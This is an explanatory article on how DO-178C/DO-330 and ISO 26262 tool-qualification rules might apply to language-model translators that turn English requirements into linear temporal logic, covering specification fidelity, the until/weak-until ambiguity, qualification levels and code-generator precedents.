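# Software tool qualification standards and language-model specification translators

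## What is a specification translator, and when does its output go unchecked?

A specification translator is a program that turns a requirement written in ordinary language into a formal specification, a statement of required behaviour in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Engineers who build aircraft, cars or industrial plant write most of their requirements as prose. Software that proves things about other software cannot work from prose, so somebody first has to rewrite each requirement as a formula. Specialists in formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with such proofs, have usually done this by hand. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) say that this expertise is scarce and costly, so organisations skip formal analysis or keep it for a few requirements. Older translators required authors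 to write in a restricted template language, but translators built on language models accept ordinary prose.

Aviation and automotive standards let engineers rely on some software tools without checking their output, if they first gather evidence about the tools. Whether a language-model translator could be used this way depends a good deal on what kinds of mistakes it can make and who would notice them.

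### From a requirement to a proof

Once the formula exists, a verifier checks the system against it. One common kind, the model checker, takes the formula and a model of the system and tries to show that every possible run of the system satisfies the formula. If some run does not, the model checker returns that run as a counterexample. A sound verifier gives very strong assurance, but only about the formula, because the prose is not part of its input.

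Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, illustrate the gap with a sorting program. The requirement is to sort a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list is useless, yet it can be proved to meet this specification because nothing in an empty list is out of order. Their benchmark also contains 182 mismatched pairs of requirement and specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and all 182 pass verification. They chose the pairs to pass despite the mismatch, so the number doesn't indicate how often such mismatches occur. The pairs do show that a specification can be wrong in many different ways and still pass verification.

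Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three language models a requirement together with C code that did not meet it, without mentioning the fault, and had the models write specifications. The code should fail verification against a faithful specification. It passed verification against some of the specifications, either because they required too little or because the model had written the program's wrong behaviour into them. The second error was more common for all three models. A translator that works from the prose alone cannot copy a program's mistakes, but its specifications can still require too little.

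These specifications lack fidelity, which is the degree to which a formal specification matches what the requirement's writers meant. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) strictly separates fidelity from the soundness of the verifier, because either can fail without the other. Tan adds that an engineer's signature on a formula records the engineer's approval but proves nothing about the formula's fidelity.

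### The relief valve

The formal language that matters most here is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977. An LTL formula describes a run, an endless sequence of steps at each of which simple statements such as "the valve is open" are either true or false. Besides the usual "and", "not" and "implies", the logic has operators for time:

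| Formula | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always | p holds now and at every later step |
| X p | next | p holds at the next step |
| p U q | until | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that |
| p W q | weak until | either p U q holds, or p holds for ever |

The only difference between until (U) and weak until (W) is that U requires q to happen eventually, while W allows q never to happen as long as p continues to hold. *Certifying the LTL Formula p Until q in Hybrid Systems* (2021) defines both and calls U the strong version. The English word "until" doesn't distinguish them, and even specialists' paraphrases can be ambiguous. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) explain "x U y" as "y eventually holds and x holds until that point", which is exact. Newcomb and Ochoa explain "a U b" as a being true at least until b becomes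 true, which leaves open whether b must ever happen.

An engineer might write the requirement "When pressure is high, the relief valve shall open at the next step and stay open until pressure is normal." Two formulas are plausible translations of it.

- Strong version: G(high implies X(open U normal))
- Weak version: G(high implies X(open W normal))

On most runs they agree. The table gives four runs, each of which starts with high pressure and a shut valve.

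| What happens | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| The valve opens at the next step and stays open; pressure returns to normal | holds | holds |
| The valve opens at the next step and stays open; pressure stays high for ever | violated | holds |
| The valve opens, then shuts again; pressure stays high for ever | violated | violated |
| Pressure is normal by the next step; the valve never opens | holds | holds |

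The formulas give different results when pressure never returns to normal and the valve stays open throughout. The valve has behaved correctly, but the strong version is violated because it also requires pressure to return to normal eventually. This requirement is the only difference between the formulas, since "open U normal" is equivalent to "open W normal" together with "normal holds eventually".

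If the requirement is meant to cover only the valve and its controller, the weak version is the better reading. If it is meant to cover the whole relief system, which has to be large enough to bring the pressure down, the strong version is better. The sentence fits both, so a translator that returns one formula leaves out the other reading, possibly without anyone noticing that there were two.

An engineer is also more likely to notice a formula that demands too much than one that demands too little, because the first tends to produce a counterexample and the second a proof. If the model of the plant lets pressure behave in any way, a model checker will reject the strong version and return the endless high-pressure run as a counterexample, which an engineer will then investigate. The checker will accept the weak version even if the valve is far too small for the job. Testing would not help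 much either, because a test is finite, and pressure that stays high with the valve open throughout the test could still return to normal later.

The last row of the table also shows that both formulas allow the valve to stay shut if pressure is back to normal by the next step, although the sentence says that the valve "shall open at the next step". Writing G(high implies X(open and (open W normal))) would fix this, but the valve would then also have to be open at the first step of normal pressure, which the author may not have wanted.

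Even the word "when" is ambiguous. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021) examines conditional sentences along two dimensions, necessity and temporality. For the valve, necessity concerns whether it may also open while pressure is not high. All three formulas above permit that, so an author who wanted the valve shut at all other times would need a stronger formula.

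### How a language model writes a formula

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The model receives the requirement, some instructions and often a few worked examples, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. This process is called sampling. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on robots that follow instructions in plain language, the model samples an entire LTL formula in this way. For the relief valve, the outcome can depend on a single draw. If the model, having written "G(high implies X(open", gives U a probability of 0.8 and W a probability of 0.2 (invented figures), then about one attempt in five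 will yield the weak version. A syntax checker will accept either formula, since both are well formed. Many models write out some reasoning first, and the reasoning may mention the case of pressure that never falls, but it comes from the same sampling process.

To measure how much the results vary, Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models 15 requirements from real specification documents and ran every combination five times, each time in a fresh session. They compared the five formulas from each combination in pairs, ignoring the choice of letters and extra brackets. Depending on the model, between 37% and 67% of the pairs matched. These figures somewhat understate the agreement, because some formulas that looked different meant the same thing.

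Repetition does not expose every error, though. One of the 15 requirements allows manual override of an automatic mode except under two special conditions, EMCON and HERO, and the models tended to make the same mistake with it. GPT-5 mini wrote a formula that amounts to G((automatic and not EMCON and not HERO) implies X override). An implication is true whenever its left side is false, as it is here under EMCON or HERO, so the formula does not restrict override in the cases where the requirement forbids it. A system that always allowed override would satisfy the formula but violate the requirement.

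### Verification and validation

Engineers use "verification" to mean showing that a product meets its specification, and "validation" to mean showing that the specification is the right one. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* cites the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 version, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Aviation uses the words in much the same way. A white paper by Siemens quotes DO-254, the standard for airborne electronic hardware, which defines validation as determining that the requirements are correct and complete.

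When a model checker proves that a valve controller satisfies the weak version, it verifies the controller against that formula. Determining whether the weak version was the right formula to prove is validation.

The translator's own work is harder to classify. If we treat the English sentence as the translator's specification, comparing the formula with it counts as verification, as long as the sentence has only one meaning. If it has two, there is nothing definite to verify against, and somebody has to ask its writers what they want. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, points out that validating software requirements is outside the scope of DO-178C, the guidance on airborne software, and falls to the system processes that come before it. A translator that picks U or W is arguably making a decision that belongs to the system engineers.

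### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification means gathering evidence that people can rely on a tool for a stated use without verifying its output. The aviation and automotive standards both require it when people rely on a tool's output without verifying it.

For aviation, the clearest statement of when a tool needs qualification is in *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper without official force. It comes from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies behind DO-178C. According to the paper, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a DO-178C process and nobody verifies its output. It does not need qualification if the project verifies the output independently of the tool, and the paper explicitly includes requirements among such outputs. Its example is the compiler, which turns source code into the code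 that runs on the aircraft. Projects typically do not qualify their compilers because they test the compiled software anyway.

Qualification earns certification credit, meaning the authority accepts that the tool satisfies an objective that would otherwise need separate work. DO-178C ties this credit to "a specific airborne system", so a translator could not be qualified once for all systems. A companion document, DO-330, sets five levels for how much evidence the authority expects.

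ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses nearly the same criterion. Conrad, Sandmann and Munier (2011) report in *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* that the standard's clause on software tools applies when work the standard requires relies on the tool functioning correctly and people do not "fully" examine or verify the relevant outputs. An engineer who looks over only every tenth formula from a translator has not fully examined its output.

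The same translator may or may not need qualification, depending on how its formulas are used. Robotics research projects, which don't have to satisfy a certification authority, treat these formulas in different ways. For *T3 Planner* (2025), annotators familiar with formal methods verify the syntax and meaning of the formulas that a language model writes. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* uses fixed rules to convert the formula's automaton, an equivalent diagram of states and transitions, back into English, so that a user can inspect it without reading LTL. In *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025), the translation module passes the formula to the planning software, which uses it to produce the robot's plan. An aircraft project that used a translator in this last way would need to qualify it if the project claimed credit for the result.

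### Two routes to trust

One can justify relying on a translated formula either by establishing in advance that the translator is good enough or by checking every formula it produces. Compiler engineers have faced the same choice. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman compare the two options in *Translation Validation*. Proving a compiler correct in advance is extremely complex, and even a minor change to the compiler means redoing the proof, so in practice the design freezes. They proposed leaving the compiler alone and automatically checking after each run that the output correctly implements the input. By the definitions above, this check is verification, although the paper calls it validation.

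The check is attractive for language models because it does not depend on how the output was produced. It works even if the translator samples its answers or its supplier replaces the model every few months. But the source and the target need a common mathematical semantics in which a program can compare them. Pnueli and colleagues could supply one because both of their languages were programming languages. An English requirement has no such semantics, and giving it one is the translator's job. Any check on the translator therefore has to rely at some point on a person or another language model to read the English, and neither provides a proof.

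Qualification has the same difficulty. Pothon describes the aim behind DO-330 as assurance that tools are at least as dependable as the manual processes they replace. To show that for a translator, somebody has to decide which formulas are acceptable for each of many test sentences, and for sentences like the one about the relief valve, this means asking whoever wrote them. Qualification mainly changes when this work is done. Experts do most of it before the project relies on the tool, whereas checking requires them to do it for every requirement, so the project still needs the scarce experts whose time the translator was meant to save.

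## How does aviation qualify a tool whose output nobody checks?

Section 12.2 of DO-178C sets out the procedure. An engineer first decides whether the tool needs qualification, then determines its tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1 (most evidence required) to TQL-5 (least). Section 12.2 refers the engineer to DO-330 for the evidence requirements.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts both documents as one way, but not the only way, of complying with its rules, in the circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D* (2017). Anyone who prefers another method must get EASA's approval and ensure an equivalent level of software safety. A translator that could not meet DO-330 could therefore still be accepted, but its user would have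 to build the whole safety argument from scratch.

### How a tool's use sets its level

A tool's qualification level depends on how critical the airborne software is and on what an error in the tool could do. DO-178C grades the software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. DO-178C also has three criteria for what a tool error could do. The software company Ansys sells tools that fall under each of the three, and its handbook *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023) explains how it classified them.

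Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software and which could therefore insert an error into it. Ansys's example is KCG, a code generator that turns a graphical model of a controller into source code. Under DO-330, the criterion also covers tools that turn requirements into lower-level requirements, or into requirements at the same level "but in a different formalism", which is relevant to specification translators.

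Criterion 3 covers a tool that can do no worse than miss an error, as long as the project claims credit only for the check the tool performs. Ansys puts its test execution tools under Criterion 3. These tools run tests and determine whether the software passed, so a fault in them could hide an error but not create one.

Criterion 2 also covers tools that can only miss errors, but it applies when the project uses the tool's result to justify cutting some other verification or development work. Ansys gives the example of Model Coverage, which measures how much of a model a set of tests exercises. Ansys argues that tests that fully cover the model also fully cover the code that KCG generates from it. A project that accepts this argument can skip measuring code coverage, which Model Coverage does not measure.

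The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on how a project uses it. Suppose a static analyser, which examines code without running it, looks for arithmetic overflows. If the project uses it to automate part of the code review, criterion 3 applies. If the project also relies on it to justify leaving out the code that would catch overflows in flight, criterion 2 applies.

| Criterion | What the tool could do | Level it needs |
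|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert an error | TQL-1 for level A software, TQL-2 for level B, TQL-3 for level C, TQL-4 for level D |
| 2 | Miss an error, when the project cuts other work because of the tool's result | TQL-4 for levels A and B, TQL-5 for levels C and D |
| 3 | Miss an error | TQL-5 for all four levels |

These are the values in the FAA and EASA circulars. The Ansys handbook lists TQL-3 for level D under criterion 1, which appears to be a misprint.

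Criterion 2 is new in DO-178C. The previous edition, DO-178B, allowed only deterministic tools to be qualified and divided them only into development and verification tools. Pothon explains the change by comparing verification activities to filters. DO-178C requires several so that one can catch what another lets through, and a project that claims credit under criterion 2 removes a filter because it considers the tool thorough enough without it. (Pothon's text names criterion 3 here, but the argument only makes sense for criterion 2.) At levels A and B, the authorities want more evidence before they agree to remove a filter. If the evidence falls short of TQL-4, the project can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and give up the extra credit.

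An appendix to DO-330 also discusses lowering a tool's level when the credit matters little or when other activities would probably catch the same errors. The project must get the authority's agreement to do this. DO-178B had a similar note that people found hard to apply, and Pothon is not sure the new text will work any better.

### What DO-330 requires

DO-330 adapts the text of DO-178 to tools. It adds a table of objectives, Table T-0, that mostly concerns the tool's user rather than its developer. The user begins by writing tool operational requirements, which describe what the tool must do in the project.

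| Objective in Table T-0 | What the project has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Establish that the tool needs qualification, and at what level |
| 2 | Define the tool operational requirements |
| 3 | Install the tool in the environment where the project will use it |
| 4 | Verify that the tool operational requirements are sound |
| 5 | Verify that the tool meets them in that environment |
| 6 | Validate them, by review or analysis, against the credit that the project claims |
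| 7 | Validate the tool itself, by running it, against the needs of the project |

For objective 4, DO-330 specifies that the requirements must be "complete, accurate, verifiable, and consistent". A more detailed paragraph elsewhere in DO-330 leaves out "verifiable", and someone in the industry asked whether the requirements still had to be verifiable. *Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020) gives the Forum for Aeronautical Software's opinion that they do. This is awkward for a specification translator, because its user would naturally want to require fidelity and would then have to explain how anyone could verify it.

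Objectives 5 and 7 both involve running the tool, but objective 5 compares it with the written requirements, while objective 7, which Pothon calls T0-7, compares it with what the project needs, whether or not anyone has written it down. A translator could meet every written requirement and still fail T0-7 if, for example, nobody had specified what it should do with a sentence that has two readings. Reviewers could notice that omission earlier, under objective T0-6, when they check whether the requirements are complete and relevant enough to support the credit.

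The developer starts from the same tool operational requirements and follows a process much like that for airborne software. The developer refines the operational requirements into tool requirements, which have to describe every function of the tool, including those this user never asked for. Someone then has to analyse the extra functions to make sure they cannot disturb the outputs the user relies on. The tool requirements also list how the tool could fail and specify how it should respond, so that it stops or reports a problem instead of producing a wrong output.

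The developer then produces the tool's architecture, detailed design and code, reviews each of them, and tests the finished tool against its requirements. The developer also checks whether the tests covered every requirement and whether they left any of the tool's code unrun. The developer and the user keep records of which versions of everything they used, and quality assurance staff confirm that the work followed the approved plans.

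At every level, the project must also analyse the tool's known problems and decide whether any of them affects the tool operational requirements. Pothon concedes this may be difficult without information from the vendor. The committee kept the requirement because a known limitation might reduce the credit the project can claim. DO-178C has a similar rule for the tools in a project's development environment. In its 2014 guide *DO-178B/C Differences Tool*, the FAA tells its engineers to confirm that the developer has identified such problems and then to assess how the developer deals with them.

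Most of what a project saves at the lower levels is evidence about the inside of the tool:

- At TQL-1 the rigour approaches that of level A software, according to the tool vendor Rapita Systems. The tests must even exercise the external components that the tool relies on, such as routines for handling files or allocating memory.
- At TQL-2 that last demand goes, although the developer must still identify the external components correctly and verify their interfaces. At TQL-3 this check on the interfaces goes too.
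- At TQL-4 the developer still has to supply complete tool requirements and some detail about the architecture, and to verify that the tool meets those requirements.
- At TQL-5 the developer need not supply anything. The user's objectives remain, together with version records, quality assurance and the analysis of known problems.

The drop from TQL-4 to TQL-5 would make the biggest difference to anyone hoping to qualify a language model. At TQL-5, a user can test the tool against the tool operational requirements without examining its internals, whereas TQL-4 and stricter levels require someone to document everything the tool does.

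Developers often use other tools to do this work, and DO-330 covers those too. A tool that could insert an error into the tool being qualified needs the same level as that tool, and one that could only fail to detect an error needs TQL-5. Criterion 2 does not apply to either kind of tool.

### Bought tools, service history and new versions

A commercial tool doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because its vendor built it before any user wrote requirements for it. DO-330 lets the vendor write a general version of the tool operational requirements and verify the tool against it. The user adds project-specific details, including limits on how the team may use the tool, and satisfies the validation objectives, T0-6 and T0-7.

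Vendors sell their share of the evidence as a qualification kit. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* describes one that includes a generic summary of the tool and the qualification results, which the user customises. Rapita Systems warns that kits generally do not cover every feature of a tool, so buyers should check that theirs covers the ones they need. A project may qualify only some of a tool's functions, but if any of those needs a level above TQL-5, the project must show that the unqualified functions cannot affect the output of the qualified ones. The user remains responsible for the whole qualification, because the authority grants it for one system at a time.

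A record of successful use can also count as evidence. Pothon thinks such a record may count for more with a tool than with airborne software, where he considers it very difficult to claim credit this way. He describes how it might work for a checking tool. A project first qualifies the tool at TQL-5, claims only the limited credit of criterion 3 and continues its other verification activities. Over time, the records may show that some of those activities have never found an error. The user can then propose to drop them and move the tool up to TQL-4 under criterion 2, using the service history as part of the evidence.

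This is reasonable if the activities could have found errors, but an activity that never finds any may be bad at finding them. That is a real concern for translated formulas. If a translator tends to write formulas that require too little, the model checker will keep returning proofs, and the record will show no errors.

The rules on change are stricter. A project can reuse an earlier qualification unchanged only if it needs the same or a lower TQL and uses the same tool version, operational requirements and environment. If only the environment changes, for example because the team gets new workstations, the user can usually handle it alone by showing that the vendor's tests still represent the new conditions and reviewing its own verification and validation. If the tool itself changes, somebody has to analyse the impact and repeat any verification the change has undermined.

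EASA lists new versions of a tool, and even new uses for an old version, among the changes a project should consider in its software change impact analysis. The FAA's guide similarly notes that choosing different options in a code generator can change the generated code. Many companies use language models that run on the supplier's computers. A project that relied on such a model would have to make sure that the supplier could not change it without notice, because otherwise the project would not know that it needed a new analysis.

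### The qualified code generator

Pothon calls the code generator, along with similar tools that generate configuration files, "the principal and perhaps only example" of a criterion 1 tool. The code generator is also the closest precedent for a specification translator, because it turns one description of behaviour into another and the project does not review its output.

DO-178C requires reviewers to compare handwritten code with the low-level requirements, the detailed statements the programmers worked from. If a project generates code from a model, the model replaces these requirements. FAQ D.8, in an appendix to DO-330, discusses how much of the review a project can skip if it has qualified the generator. The FAQs are supporting information rather than guidance, and the committee approved this one only after what Pothon calls "a difficult and extended discussion".

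By its account, a qualified generator can earn credit for six objectives. The source code must:

1. comply with the low-level requirements
2. comply with the software architecture
3. be verifiable
4. conform to the coding standards
5. be traceable to the low-level requirements
6. be accurate and consistent

The project still has to determine the code's maximum running time and stack memory use each time, as part of objective 6, because neither can be worked out until the code exists. It also has to confirm that the generator processed all the input files, because even a perfect generator cannot translate a file it was not given.

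A qualified generator can reduce testing as well as reviews. DO-178C requires tests of the compiled program against the low-level requirements, and FAQ D.8 describes three ways to handle them. A project can write the tests from the low-level requirements as usual, or from the requirements one level up, which engineers used to build the model. It can also rely on the generator's qualification and verify a representative set of input files once, instead of testing every new version of the software. The third option saves the most work, but the project has to show that this one-time verification is equivalent to the tests it replaces.

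All this credit depends on the translation rules. The tool requirements must contain every rule the generator uses to turn a model into code. Reviewers then check that each rule is correct, and testers check that the generator implements it.

A simple signal filter from the Ansys handbook illustrates what such rules have to cover. In Scade, the language of Ansys's models, an engineer can write it in one line:

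y = init -> K1\*u - K2\*pre(y)

The arrow separates the first cycle from all later ones, and "pre" stands for a value from the previous cycle. The output y starts at init, and in every later cycle it equals K1 times the current input u, minus K2 times the previous output. To translate this line, a generator needs a rule for the arrow that determines how the generated code detects its first cycle, and a rule for "pre" that determines where the code stores the old output and when it overwrites it. Code that overwrote the old value too early would compute wrong results from then on.

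Engineers will use the generator on thousands of models that its developers never saw. The qualification evidence can cover those models because each one combines constructs for which the developers have written, reviewed and tested a rule. If the generator followed an unwritten rule, nobody could review that rule or derive tests from it, and nobody could then argue that results from the tested models apply to untested ones.

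Pothon says that qualifying such a tool takes about as much work as developing the airborne software itself. In *TQL-1 Qualification of a Model-Based Code Generator* (2016), Taft identifies testing as a major cost. Companies still qualify these tools. For example, Thales wrote a generator that turns XML files into source code for a level B avionics system and qualified it at TQL-2 (*Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool*, Aviation Today, 2017).

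### What SCADE KCG had to show

KCG is the best-documented example, although most of the public information comes from its maker. Companies have used SCADE for Airbus flight controls, Pratt & Whitney engine controls and the safety systems of nuclear power plants. According to Electronic Specifier's *Esterel Technologies Expands Certification Coverage with SCADE*, early versions of KCG qualified as a development tool under DO-178B. In 2006 the French company Esterel Technologies, which then owned SCADE, chose the programming language Objective Caml for a new version. *Experience Report* describes how challenging this was under such rigorous standards.

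The version in the Ansys handbook, KCG 6.6, has TQL-1, so a project can use it for level A software without verifying the code. The handbook lists the documents that Ansys delivers to users for this purpose, and certification authorities have audited them on several past projects. They include:

- a qualification plan
- the tool operational requirements, which also contain the coding rules that the generated code must obey
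- a reference manual for the Scade language
- a point-by-point analysis of how KCG complies with DO-330 at TQL-1
- records of the exact version of the tool and of the environment that Ansys used
- an accomplishment summary, which reports how far the work met the plan and lists the tool's limitations and unresolved defects

Ansys keeps the design data, source code and test cases on its own premises, where the authorities can inspect them. A tool can qualify with unresolved defects, as long as users have a list of them and can judge whether any affect their project.

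Much of the case rests on the language manual, which formally defines which Scade models are correct and uses a mixture of text and mathematics to define what a correct model means. KCG checks each model against the manual's definition of correctness and generates no code if the model fails. If the model passes, KCG generates code that behaves according to the model's defined meaning. Users still have to check the log after each run to confirm that KCG reported no errors.

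Ansys also made the generated code easy to reason about. It has no recursion or unbounded loops, never allocates memory while running, and includes names and comments that refer back to the model. These restrictions leave the developers fewer kinds of output to test.

### Why compilers usually go unqualified

KCG's output still has to go through a compiler. Since the compiler's output is the program that flies, criterion 1 would seem to require TQL-1 for the compiler on level A software. But projects test the compiled program anyway, so qualifying the compiler would cost a lot and save little.

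If a project drops some of the low-level tests because it trusts a qualified code generator, it also loses tests that might have exposed a compiler error. FAQ D.8 raises the question of how to verify the compiler in that case, and Ansys answers it with a test suite called the Compiler Verification Kit. The kit contains a sample of C code with every elementary construct that KCG can generate, plus many combinations of them. Users compile the sample with their own compiler and settings, run it on the target computer and compare the results with reference values. They must also confirm that their own code is no more complex than the sample. Ansys can build a representative sample only because KCG generates a restricted form of C.

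There is now one exception to the usual practice, a C compiler called CompCert. Its developers have proved mathematically that the machine code it generates behaves as the source program prescribes. *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), by the compiler's vendor, AbsInt, reports that CompCert was qualified in early 2026 for a computer on two regional airliners, the ATR 42 and ATR 72. AbsInt says this is the first time a project can claim certification credit for critical avionics software by using a compiler. Such a project can replace some tests of the compiled program with proofs about its source code.

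### The generator cannot tell whether the model is right

According to Pothon, qualifying a code generator establishes that "what is in the model is in the code". FAQ D.8 explicitly says that nobody should use the generator to verify the model.

KCG does reject some bad models. In an example from the Ansys handbook, the throttle command depends on itself within the same cycle, so no order of computation would work. KCG detects the circular dependency and does not generate code. But if the engineer who wrote the filter above had typed a minus sign where the design called for a plus, the model would still be a correct Scade model with a definite meaning, and KCG would translate it faithfully into code that does the wrong thing.

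People have to catch that error in other ways. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, requires every model to have a complete set of higher-level requirements, separate from the model. Engineers review the model against those requirements and simulate it with test cases derived from them. They also measure whether the test cases exercised the whole model, partly to find behaviour that no requirement calls for. In the process Ansys recommends, these higher-level requirements are mostly text.

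A specification translator would work between the text and the first formal description, a step that KCG's qualification does not cover. KCG can reject a faulty model because the Scade manual defines which models are correct and what they mean. A translator's developers would have to decide for themselves which English sentences it should reject, and write that decision into the tool requirements.

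## How do the tool confidence levels of ISO 26262 work?

ISO 26262 differs from the aviation scheme mainly in that a tool's level depends on how likely the rest of the project is to catch the tool's errors. A car project can therefore lower a tool's level by checking its output more thoroughly, without changing the tool itself.

The rules are in Part 8, Clause 11 of the standard, and they apply to more than compilers and code generators. *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains* (Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, 2012) also includes version control systems and the many small helper programs that connect one tool to the next. Engineers first classify each tool by how much evidence the project needs about it, then qualify only the tools that need evidence.

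### Tool impact and tool error detection

Classification starts from the tool's use cases, the jobs it does in the project. The engineers rate each use case on two scales.

Tool impact (TI) concerns whether a tool malfunction could put an error into the safety-related system or fail to reveal one that is already there. The rating is TI1 if the engineers can argue that neither could happen, and TI2 otherwise. A program that only formats meeting minutes would be TI1.

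Tool error detection (TD) expresses how confident the engineers are that a safeguard would prevent the malfunction or expose the wrong output. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence gives TD2, and all other cases give TD3. The safeguard can be inside the tool, such as self-monitoring, or elsewhere in the project, such as a review or a test.

The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

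| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. If a tool has several use cases with different levels, the highest level determines what evidence the project needs. *LLVM in the Automotive Industry* (Urribarri, 2025) describes the TCL as a measure of how much trust a project needs to place in the tool. The name is a little misleading, because TCL3 doesn't mean that a tool deserves the most confidence.

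According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, many papers and marketing texts misread TD3 as "low" confidence, when it covers every case in which nobody has established high or medium confidence. A project can always choose TD3 without further analysis, but it needs strong arguments and evidence for TD1. The definitions don't quantify "high" and "medium", so the choice of level depends a good deal on who makes the argument and who reviews it.

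### One code generator, two levels

The *Best Practice Guideline* (2020) from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronics manufacturers' association, gives the example of a tool that generates C code from a model. The tool is always TI2, since a wrong translation could put an error into the car's software. If the project does not check the code, the tool is rated TD3 and therefore TCL3. If the project fully verifies the code with tests, reviews and static analysis, the tool is rated TD1 and therefore TCL1.

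Such verification often relies mainly on back-to-back testing, in which engineers simulate the model, run the compiled code on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This is easy to automate because nobody has to work out the correct outputs beforehand.

The signal filter from the discussion of KCG, y = init -> K1\*u - K2\*pre(y), shows what the comparison can catch. Suppose init = 0, K1 = 1, K2 = 0.5 and the input is always 1. A faulty generator might write code that overwrites the stored previous output with K1 times the input before reading the old value.

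| Cycle | Model's output | Faulty code's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The comparison exposes the fault in the second cycle. The outputs happen to match in the third cycle, so a test of that cycle alone would have missed the fault.

Back-to-back testing may not justify TD1 on its own. Conrad's *Verification and Validation According to ISO 26262* notes that it may miss unintended functions, which are code behaviors the model does not call for. If the extra code runs only on an input that no test includes, the outputs will still match. Conrad suggests that engineers compare how much of the model and how much of the code the tests exercise, and investigate any discrepancy. He also suggests a code review limited to confirming that every part of the code traces back to the model. These methods all use the model as the reference, so the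 workflow has a separate stage of reviews and tests to check the model against its written requirements.

The software company MathWorks had its own code generator classified in this way. Conrad, Munier and Rauch, in *Qualifying Software Tools According to ISO 26262* (2010), report that the certification body TÜV SÜD accepted TD1, and hence TCL1, for users who follow the entire workflow. Users who follow only part of it, but enough for medium confidence, get TD2 and TCL2. (Rauch worked for TÜV SÜD and the other two for MathWorks.)

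ZVEI lists two other ways to bring the generator down to TCL1. The project can run a checking program made for that generator, or generate the code with a second generator and compare the results. The second option relies on the assumption that two generators are unlikely to fail in the same way.

These ratings apply only to the process the engineers analysed. If a team later drops the second generator, the argument for TCL1 may no longer hold, even though the first generator has not changed.

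### The four qualification methods

For a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, the project can either add checks until the tool reaches TCL1 or qualify the tool. Clause 11 lists four qualification methods. How strongly it recommends each one depends on the TCL and on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) of the software, which runs from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). In the table, ++ means "highly recommended" and + means "recommended".

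| Method | TCL2, ASIL A to C | TCL2, ASIL D | TCL3, ASIL A and B | TCL3, ASIL C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | + | ++ | + |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | ++ | + | ++ | + |
| Validation of the tool | + | ++ | + | ++ |
| Development to a safety standard | + | ++ | + | ++ |

These values come from Conrad and colleagues, who took them from the final draft of the first edition, and the compiler company TASKING publishes the same ones. The recommendations for TCL2 and TCL3 differ only at ASIL C, so the main benefit of lowering a tool's level comes from reaching TCL1.

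itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* describes confidence from use as a documented operating history that is relevant to the planned use, so a large number of satisfied customers is not enough. Evaluating the development process means assessing how the developer built the tool. The fourth method requires the developer to have followed a safety standard while building it.

Validation means testing the tool itself. In a set of slides, Wildmoser calls this "translator validation", as opposed to Pnueli and colleagues' translation validation, which checks every output. The tests need to show that the tool does not fail in ways the project team would probably miss. Testers can therefore use the classification to decide which failures to focus on, and failures that a later check would almost certainly catch need less attention.

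A project does not have to use all four methods. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018), where a table offers alternatives, the project chooses a suitable combination and should prefer the more strongly recommended methods. It can use a single method if it can justify that choice, so a TCL3 tool for ASIL D software could qualify through validation alone.

MathWorks qualified its code generator and its PolySpace code verifier by combining validation with an evaluation of the development process. It reused tests from its DO-178B qualification kit for PolySpace. As in aviation, the user remains responsible, though Conrad and colleagues explain that customers can rely on this work if they use the tools as MathWorks assumed. Customers who use them differently have to repeat the classification, but they can still rely on MathWorks' qualification if the resulting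 TCL is no higher.

### Classifying a whole tool chain

A tool's TD rating often depends on other tools, because one tool's output is the next one's input. Wildmoser and colleagues presented a way to classify all of a project's tools together at SAFECOMP 2012, a conference on computer safety. They worked for Validas, a Munich company that had also built software for the purpose, the Tool Chain Analyzer. Their method has six steps:

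1. List the tools.
2. Identify the use cases of each tool.
3. Determine the tool impact of each use case.
4. Identify the ways in which each TI2 use case could fail.
5. Assign to each potential failure the measures that would detect or prevent it.
6. Compute the TCL of each use case and each tool.

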